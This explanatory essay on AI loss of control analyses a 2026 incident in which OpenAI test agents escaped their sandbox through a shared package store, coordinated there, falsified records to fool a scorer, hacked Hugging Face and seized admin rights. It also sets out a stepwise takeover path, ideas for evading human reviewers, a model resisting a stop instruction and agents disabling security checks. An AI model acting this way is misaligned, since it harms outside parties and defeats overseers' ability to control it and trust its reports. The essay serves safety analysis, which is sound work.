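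In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claims using only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but asked for only minor changes. According to the blogger thezvi, METR doubts the method but agrees that the risk is low.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a related METR report, for which four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous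 years, mostly because of help from AI models. If so, assessments of what agents can do will become outdated sooner. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version, saying it could help competitors. The company has said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, but Mother Jones points out that this access depends on company policy.

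## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident: what power the agents gained and how they lost it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment, broke into the company Hugging Face, and took control of some of OpenAI's own research computers. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations and had no part in the test. A few months earlier, METR had judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments.

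Most of the known facts come from two reports published in late August. One is OpenAI's technical report, which covers the incident from the first signs in spring to the clean-up. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines what the agents wrote and why they joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

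The three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's earlier training incidents, the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems, or the quality of its safeguards. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, so they relied on AI agents to read most of the material. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not notice the model lying, but they are not confident that they would have.

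### The test and the early signs

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. Each agent receives a program with a specified weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it turned off the filters that block dangerous requests in its products. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could all install software from a shared internal store called Artifactory.

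About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The company had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available but had reduced safeguards in the test.

The trouble began in training on 8 May, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. OpenAI had accidentally made the task impossible. The agent kept working and tried to get onto the internet through Artifactory, a store for software packages, but failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in the store asking for a missing protein file, and other agents soon found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used the store to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed some of the notes and some of the forbidden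 access.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic brought Artifactory down. Responders then discovered that agents had administrator control, took Artifactory offline, and built a replacement with the known weakness blocked. They restarted the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the message board's significance.

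Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

### How 700 agents came to attack Hugging Face

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the new round of tests, and gave some of them enough computing budget to run for days. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as intended. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test, but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

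On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help in the rebuilt store. Three hours later, 53 agents were posting there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They assigned work, set up mailboxes, and asked one another to wait when two groups needed the same equipment.

Within a few hours, the agents found a general way to work out the hidden data for any task. They could have submitted that data for full marks, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI was not running such a check. The agents spent the following days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to deceive it, and some falsified small parts of their own activity records.

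Several agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might give the others useful information. One agent told another to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and the other agent accepted.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this research. Agents hoped to find records of earlier test runs there, which might contain clues about the scorer. On 10 July, an agent found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and shared them on the board. The next day, agents began running their own programs on Hugging Face's servers. Within 13 hours of starting on one server, they had administrator access to several groups of machines. They also copied four private collections of code.

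About 700 agents took part. Wijk and colleagues used AI classifiers to examine the motives of 100 that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one motive.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever they could reach | 44 |
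| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The classifiers classified learning about the scorer as the main motive for about 60 of the agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for about 30. OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more. These agents kept going after they had an answer because they expected someone to check it. An agent looking only for an answer would have had no reason to continue.

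Many agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, but this very rarely stopped them. At least one refused to take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because it considered that unethical, but kept using the stolen credentials. Cotra told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the agents hardly considered telling a human, and that those that considered it decided against it.

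Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined. Patel thinks this is partly because they were copies of the same model with similar instructions, so if one found a reason to join, the others probably would too. A thousand employees with different characters would be more likely to include someone who reported the plan.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them, but do not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

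### What the agents controlled inside OpenAI

OpenAI discovered its part in the attack because other agents' activity stood out on 19 July. Its monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later.

| What agents controlled or obtained | When (UTC) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| The original software store, as administrators | 26 June to 5 July | Took it offline and replaced it |
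| The new software store, as administrators | From 13 July, and again on 19 July | Removed the agents' accounts on 20 July, and later removed the store from the test environment |
| 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including some for the security monitoring tool | 19 July, 14:43 | Stopped the runs, though this could not erase any copies |
| A computer that hosted the store, then the cluster (group of machines) it belonged to | 19 July, from 15:59 | Began stopping the runs at 17:37, then rebuilt the cluster |
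| Parts of the live test, including connections that other agents used | 19 July, from 16:50 | Began stopping the runs at 17:37 |

The agents controlled the cluster for less than two hours before people began to stop them, while the first group had controlled the original store for about nine days. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. However, the agents created connections that could have exposed part of OpenAI's internal research system to the internet.

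Some of the agents on 19 July ran on a different unreleased model. They found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain administrator rights. Agents could therefore benefit from a break-in by an earlier group that was no longer running.

Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. Later that day, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, and the two investigations turned out to be of the same attack. OpenAI rebuilt the affected cluster, its database and its storage. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down every run of the research model and its close relatives, but it then found another version still in use and shut that down on 29 July.

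### Whether the agents had power over OpenAI

The agents clearly took actions that OpenAI opposed, so the working test depends on whether the company could have prevented or reversed them without unacceptable sacrifice. Whether it could have prevented them depends on the date. On 27 June, its staff knew about the message board and could have stopped the run, but chose not to. Between 8 and 19 July, they could also have stopped the agents at any time, but did not know that they needed to. The agents' power in those days depended on nobody noticing what they were doing, and they lost most of it when somebody noticed.

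The agents' power was also narrow, because it covered part of a research environment rather than the whole company. OpenAI could reverse most of the damage, although it had to rebuild a lot of equipment and give up a model it had trained. The agents did have some power, but it would be misleading to call it control of OpenAI.

Hugging Face was in a worse position because it did not run the agents, so it could lock them out but not shut them down. Patel cites Hugging Face's report of a "self-respawning fleet across 11 nodes" and says that the company had to wipe and rebuild one of its main clusters. It could replace its passwords, but it could not delete the agents' copies of its private data. The argument against takeover considers only a system's operators, but Hugging Face, as an outsider, had much less ability to stop the agents than their operators did.

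The first of the argument's four premises failed completely. The models produced only text, but software ran the commands in that text, and some of those commands took over servers.

The second premise, that a model acts only when prompted, was still true in a narrow sense. In the period that Wijk and colleagues studied, people had launched the runs and given each agent a task and a budget. Cotra told Patel that the agents did not have permission to start new ones. But the agents took instructions from one another. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that no person had asked for and that came from a single coordinating agent.

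It is less clear whether the third premise, that a model has no aims of its own, held. The agents showed no lasting wish to rule OpenAI, and their efforts started from a task that people had given them. But nobody had asked them to deceive a scorer, collect credentials or help other agents, and they pursued these aims for days. They also sought access to more machines as an instrumental goal, because it was useful for almost all of their projects. An operator who relied on the premise would not have expected the agents to do any of these things.

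The off switch worked when people used it, so the fourth premise held better than the others. But OpenAI used it late, and took ten days after the alert to find the last version of the model. The agents were also easier to detect than they might have been. Cotra points out that the agents on 19 July were "really loud" as soon as they gained administrator access, which alerted the security team.

### Cotra's path to takeover

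Soon after the investigation, Cotra wrote in a personal capacity that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was estimating how far the agents had progressed towards a takeover, not the probability of one. Her starting point was the typical cheating of six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that its program passed. The path to takeover she describes goes through the AI company itself.

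| Step | What happened in July | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agents start a lasting deployment inside the company without anyone's knowledge | Agents gained administrator control of a cluster | Any known deployment that outlasted the test |
| They compromise the systems that should detect them | They read credentials for the monitoring tool | Any report that they disabled it, and it had already raised the alert |
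| The company keeps providing computing power and training better models, which join the hidden group | A different model used keys that earlier agents had left behind | Any known tampering with a new model's training data |
| The company hands over more work, until the group controls it and its future models | OpenAI was already giving much of its research work to agents | Control of the company's decisions |
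| Governments and armed forces come to depend on these models, which then seize power | Nothing comparable | The whole step |

Based on the table, "more than 50%" seems too high as a measure of progress along this path. The agents completed at most parts of the first three steps. The last two steps are much larger, and they also depend on people continuing to hand over work after seeing incidents like this one.

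Cotra has a better argument about what the agents could have done with the abilities they already had. They paid little attention to people because the ExploitGym paper had led them to expect an automated scorer. She thinks that if they had read that human reviewers would check for cheating, they might have put the same effort into deceiving the reviewers, for example by watching the staff's messages and making their own activity less noticeable. This is speculation, and nobody outside OpenAI can test it because the company has restricted access to the model. But it is plausible, since similar models discuss human motives well when they act as chatbots.

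In late August, she expected that agents would be able to set up a hidden, lasting deployment within about six months. Whether she is right will depend partly on how much AI companies improve their security by then.

Redwood Research argues that agents that coordinate could contribute to a later takeover even if they care mostly about their present tasks. They might weaken a company's security, leave a way back in, or spread habits that later models pick up. The July incident offers some support for this. The research model had been in training while the first message board existed, and after OpenAI wiped that board, its agents created a new one. Training had rewarded some of the same behaviour, so they did not need a long-term plan.

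### Loss of control, missing limits, or an unlucky combination

The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks that loss of control has already begun. Hindustan Times reports that he told a conference in November that escaped agents had broken into Hugging Face, then "came back and took control of a large part of OpenAI as well". This overstates what happened at OpenAI, where the agents took over part of a research environment. OpenAI says that this break-in was separate from the events that led to the one at Hugging Face.

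Russell's main claim is easier to defend. For several days, OpenAI could not reliably direct or contain its agents. That counts as a loss of control under definitions that do not require the loss to be permanent. It was not a strict loss of control under Stix and colleagues' scheme, because the effects were limited and people regained control. OpenAI did lose control of some agents for a time, but that is a much less dramatic claim than saying that humanity has begun to lose control of AI.

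Other commentators object to saying that the agents "went rogue". They call the incident a *WarGames* problem because the agents, like the film's computer, pursued the objective that people had given them, and the company failed to set proper limits. There is plenty of evidence of that failure. OpenAI had removed safeguards, given agents a shared store, and let the test continue after the alert in June. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a powerful agent with a lot of time and money and an impossible task as a recipe for disaster.

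OpenAI had set limits, and the agents got around them. Their instructions told them to use only the specified weakness, and the test environment was supposed to keep them off the internet. Nobody connected the agents to Hugging Face the way officials connect the computer to the missiles in *WarGames*. OpenAI is responsible for the incident however it is described. Calling the agents rogue may wrongly suggest resentment or a wish for freedom, but calling the incident a failure to set limits leaves out the agents' ability to defeat the limits they had.

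OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other agents away from their work. But its investigation makes the behaviour look less unusual. During one of the training runs behind the research model, attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common, and some earned rewards. Unauthorised messages between agents did not become much more frequent, but the serious ones did. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) adds that some agents cheated on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

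The company also argues that its ordinary products are much safer. In early experiments, those products' software and instructions reduced the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems by more than a hundredfold. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These results are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI, and Wijk and colleagues did not check them. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and nobody did in June. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

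### Other incidents

Several other incidents look similar in a headline but differ in whether the agents had to overcome a barrier.

| Incident | What the system did | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside system and read a user's personal information after failing to abort | Misconfigured test |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Reached a real business with a name like its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records | Misconfigured test |
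| Anthropic, internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then backed off | Misconfigured test |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed | Misconfigured test |
| OpenAI, May and July | Gained forbidden internet access, and in July attacked Hugging Face | Circumvented barrier |
| OpenAI, disclosed 18 November | Wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them | Neither |

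Correct settings would have prevented the damage in Anthropic's four cases. OpenAI's agents escaped on their own, so the company needs several barriers, and the others must keep working when an agent defeats one. A misconfigured test can still do as much harm as an escape to a business like the one that lost its records.

The November case is stranger because the agent prepared to act secretly with no obvious benefit to its task. OpenAI suspects that training models to resist malicious instructions contributed to this, but is not sure.

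The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's Loss of Control Observatory tracks reported incidents to gauge the overall trend. According to Hindustan Times, it counted an average of 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with a previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. The recent total, about 340 incidents in a month, is good evidence that people often report such behaviour and that it is not confined to a few laboratories' tests.

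The count cannot show whether agents are becoming less reliable. The August figure is only about 8 percent above the March peak, so if use of agents grew by more than that, the number of reported incidents per use fell. The Hugging Face attack was also disclosed during the 30 days, which may have made people more likely to notice and report other cases. A daily total also doesn't show how serious the incidents were. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 actions in which models used social engineering, 17 of them by Mythos 5. These could reasonably be counted as 19 incidents or as one.

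A count of reports also misses whatever companies don't disclose. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI had not told the public. After the researchers published their findings in September, the company conceded that its disclosure practices "need to expand", CTech reports. If companies disclose more, the count will rise even if their agents behave no worse.

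## Power that people hand over

All four premises of the argument against takeover concern a system that has to take power from its operators. They apply much less to power that people give away. In *Colossus*, the president hands over the missiles before the machine has done anything wrong, and Cotra's path to takeover depends on companies giving agents more and more work. People can also hand over power without deciding to, through a series of sensible choices about who should do which job.

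### From delegation to dependence

Suppose a company runs payroll for 3,000 small businesses and employs 40 programmers. It lets AI agents fix minor bugs, and a programmer reads every change before it goes live. The agents do this well, so the managers give them larger jobs.

Reading a change takes half an hour and costs the company $50. A faulty change that slips through costs $2,000 on average. If a share $p$ of the changes is faulty and readers catch every fault, reading pays for itself when:

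$$2{,}000\,p > 50, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 2.5\%$$

In the first year, 10 percent of the agents' changes are faulty, so reading a change, which costs $50, saves $200 on average. By the second year only 1 percent are faulty, and reading one saves $20. The managers reasonably tell staff to read only the changes that affect payments, and they have another AI system review the rest.

But the $2,000 figure comes from past faults, so it leaves out any disaster that hasn't happened yet. Reading code also keeps programmers familiar with it, and the managers did not count that benefit.

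Over the next two years, most of the programmers leave and the company doesn't replace them. The eight who remain mostly write instructions for agents. The software has grown to five times its old size, and nobody can explain how it calculates back pay. Rival firms have made the same savings and cut their prices, so the company would lose customers if it raised its prices to rehire 30 programmers.

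In the first year, switching off the agents would only have delayed some new features. By the fourth year, the company has no other way to update its software when tax rules change in January. If it switches the agents off in December, 3,000 employers may pay their staff the wrong amount.

Now suppose the managers discover that the agents keep disabling a slow security check to finish jobs sooner. The managers forbid this, but the agents keep doing it. The managers could stop the agents within minutes, but they tolerate the behaviour because stopping would cost too much. By the working test, the agents have power over the company in this one matter, even though they never seized anything and the off switch works.

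If a competing model can read the same code and take over the work within days, the company still depends on AI agents in general, much as it depends on electricity, but no particular system has power over it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a related point about whole societies, that depending on AI does not necessarily disempower them.

Switching models will not help if the new one has the same bad habit, and it may be slow if years of notes and custom tools work only with the old one. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, calls even a change in a model's personality "a whole new switching cost". When switching is hard, the model's supplier also gains power, because it can raise its prices.

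### Whether people keep checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Students with an automated aid missed 41 percent of the events that the aid failed to flag, while students without one missed 3 percent. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges showed it was wrong.

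Experience only partly protects people from accepting an AI's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 percent of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20 percent right and the most experienced about 45 percent.

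These rates overstate the harm from bad advice, because people make some of the same mistakes without it. A 2012 review of medical decision software by Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt accounted for this by pooling studies that had a comparison group. It found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent.

There is also some evidence that people lose skills. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without the AI, doctors found growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain part of the fall.

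This research supports the middle of the payroll story, in which people overlook errors and become less able to find them. It provides much less evidence about the end, because a clinic can switch off its AI and let doctors practise again. Following advice that is usually right is also sensible, and may lead to fewer mistakes overall than working alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, therefore distinguishes deference from disempowerment and does not treat deference as a problem in itself.

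### How much work AI companies have handed over

AI companies probably delegate more to AI than anyone else. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code it added to its products and internal systems in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. By September the share had passed 90 percent, according to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

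AI can write a large share of the code without making the same share of the decisions. Anthropic has also tried to measure who directs the work, using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

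In August 2026, Claude worked at AL4, which Anthropic calls "leading", in 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic said that Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work it measured. That limit matters, but supervision could still be very light, because AL4 requires a person to supervise without specifying how closely.

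The company's monitoring figures give a better idea of how closely people look. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those cases reached a person. AI therefore does nearly all the checking, as in the payroll company after its second year. This may be the only practical arrangement with so many agents, but it means people depend on AI to decide what they should see.

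Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. This suggests that people's decisions still matter, but Gwern argued that such delays also give a company a strong incentive to involve people less. Some teams could need more than half the working week to read everything that Claude produced in interactive sessions, according to iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

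The same internal study found that beginners' share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27 percent in January 2025 to 9 percent in June 2026. If experienced people are best at resisting wrong suggestions, as they were in the mammography experiment, a company that trains fewer beginners may later run short of good reviewers. But Anthropic was growing fast and reorganising at the time, so the study cannot show that AI caused the fall.

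All these figures need some caution. Anthropic sells Claude and has been preparing to sell its own shares, so it benefits from reports that Claude is indispensable. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February case about the risks of automated research and found the conclusion inadequately supported and the staff survey behind it weak. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR did a longer study in the autumn and found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the public evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

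### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to whole societies. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
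3. If AI replaces human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on changing laws and public opinion.
6. If all of them drift away from what people want, people may lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently and even fatally.

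This argument doesn't require any AI system to disobey anyone or want power, so Kulveit and colleagues think that making each system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent the outcome.

Shops stock coffee because people have money to buy it, and people have money mostly because someone needs their work. Workers have received about 60 percent of American national income for more than a century. States also extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

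Countries that rely on oil revenue offer a rough test of this idea. Many of their governments do not depend on taxes from their citizens and are not very accountable to them. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it remained one. This suggests that it is dangerous for citizens to lose economic leverage, but that strong institutions can survive the loss, at least while the state still needs people to run it.

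Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, through investments or government payments, while AI systems make a growing share of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford necessities because AI operations outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment would be harder to notice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that people could keep their formal authority after losing all real influence, like a king who still signs laws but has no power to refuse them.

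The process could begin well before AI replaces anyone completely. According to *Who's in Charge?*, people will probably first have to compete with teams that combine people and AI assistants. If such a team wins business because it is faster, its choices will spread, even if they reflect the assistant's leanings more than the human members' values.

Firms and workers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". This would make the expectation partly self-fulfilling. Anthropic's hiring figures are consistent with this but do not prove it.

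Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that people in these scenarios hardly fight back. He points out that every feedback loop Kulveit and colleagues describe makes matters worse, while many movements in history have slowed or redirected a technology. He expects serious conflict over AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive, because people anticipate them. Following the historian Alex Roland, he compares technology to an open door that people can choose whether to go through.

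Jedlička is right that people are unlikely to hand over power without opposition. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but they expect economic pressure to wear it down. The outcome may depend on when people resist. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so workers have far more leverage before AI can replace them than afterwards. The public may also be divided. The largest protest over a chatbot so far, the campaign for GPT-4o, demanded that OpenAI keep it running.

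Another objection is that machines cannot own anything, so their owners will still decide what they do. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI work may be too fast and complex for owners to oversee. But if owners do remain in control, the argument instead implies that a small number of people will gain power at everyone else's expense.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give the main opposing account in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society a great deal without escaping human control. They argue that people can make a system more capable while still limiting its power to change its surroundings. They add in a companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that many limits on a system's power are and should be external to it, so that it can't remove them by improving its own design.

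They also expect adoption to be slow, because organisations have to redesign their work, retrain staff and sometimes change the law. Air traffic control, for example, still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although this is known to be expensive. Medicine is another example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists. According to the magazine Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but employs 55 percent more radiologists than it did in 2016.

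Organisations also have selfish reasons to keep people in charge. They are liable for accidents, and customers leave after a bad one. Cruise, which ran driverless taxis, lost its California permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service the following year. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing part of human work to consist of controlling AI. Anthropic's study found some movement in this direction, with setting up, directing and supervising AI rising from 10 percent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026.

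AI companies have changed how they work faster than slow adoption would suggest. In about a year and a half, the share of Anthropic's code written by hand fell from nearly all to less than a tenth. Programming is unusually easy to hand over, however, because programmers can build their own tools, test the results and undo most mistakes. Other businesses also delegate a good deal when they use AI at all. In September 2025, Anthropic found that 77 percent of business use through its software interface was automation, compared with about half of use on its consumer site.

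Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without first getting its aims right, and that this isn't particularly hard. The July attack on Hugging Face weakens this part of their case too. OpenAI's agents got past several external limits, including the barrier that was supposed to keep them off the internet, but people eventually stopped them with external controls.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Claude has since raised about three times as much extra money for charity as professional canvassers did, but the donors were only giving away part of a £1 bonus, which is a very weak test of that prediction.

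The two accounts disagree more about how organisations will respond to AI than about what AI will be able to do, and researchers could observe much of that response.

| What to look for | Favours gradual disempowerment | Favours normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that switch off their agents for a week as a drill | Most cannot serve their customers | Most carry on, more slowly |
| Firms that keep people in charge of decisions | They lose business to firms that do not | They keep it, because they have fewer accidents |
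| Reviewers who receive deliberately faulty work | They miss more faults each year | They go on catching most of them |
| Responses to serious incidents | Companies soon loosen their limits again | New limits last |
| Labour's share of national income | It falls for years, and voters fail to protect their influence | It holds steady, or people keep their influence in other ways |

The evidence so far is mixed. Since the Hugging Face attack, some banks have prepared to operate without their agents, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But many companies were already letting AI take actions that had recently required a person's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as partly a prescription, since it assumes that people will use their chances to shape AI. The payroll company's managers had several such chances and did not use them.

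### A few people with obedient machines

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that most people could lose power even if AI systems always obeyed their operators. Anyone trying to seize a country normally needs the help of soldiers and officials, who may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. If machines could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer need their consent.

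Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this might happen. The head of a state or company could replace staff with AI systems loyal to that person rather than to the law. Someone could secretly train a loyalty into a model that the government and armed forces later adopt, and that loyalty might pass to later models if the compromised model helps build them. Or a few people at an AI company could keep its most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan strategy, develop weapons or break into computers.

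In all of these cases, the AI has no power over the people who control it. They can correct it or switch it off, so it passes any safety test that checks only whether its operators are in charge. Everyone else, like the payroll company's customers, has no way to switch it off.

The danger is still hypothetical, because current AI systems cannot replace an army or a civil service. But it does not require the AI to have aims of its own, and ambitious people have attempted coups many times. The two kinds of takeover could also combine. Plotters would have to trust their AI systems with a lot of power and could not easily ask other people to help supervise them, so a system with hidden aims would have an unusually good opportunity to take power itself.

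Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, having outsiders check models for secret loyalties, and sharing access to the most capable systems among several institutions. A system that can reject an unlawful order may also reject a lawful one by mistake, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when researchers sent it a genuine instruction to stop. Developers can reduce this risk by training a system to decline tasks but never resist shutdown. A would-be dictator could then switch the system off, but would still have to find someone else to do the work.
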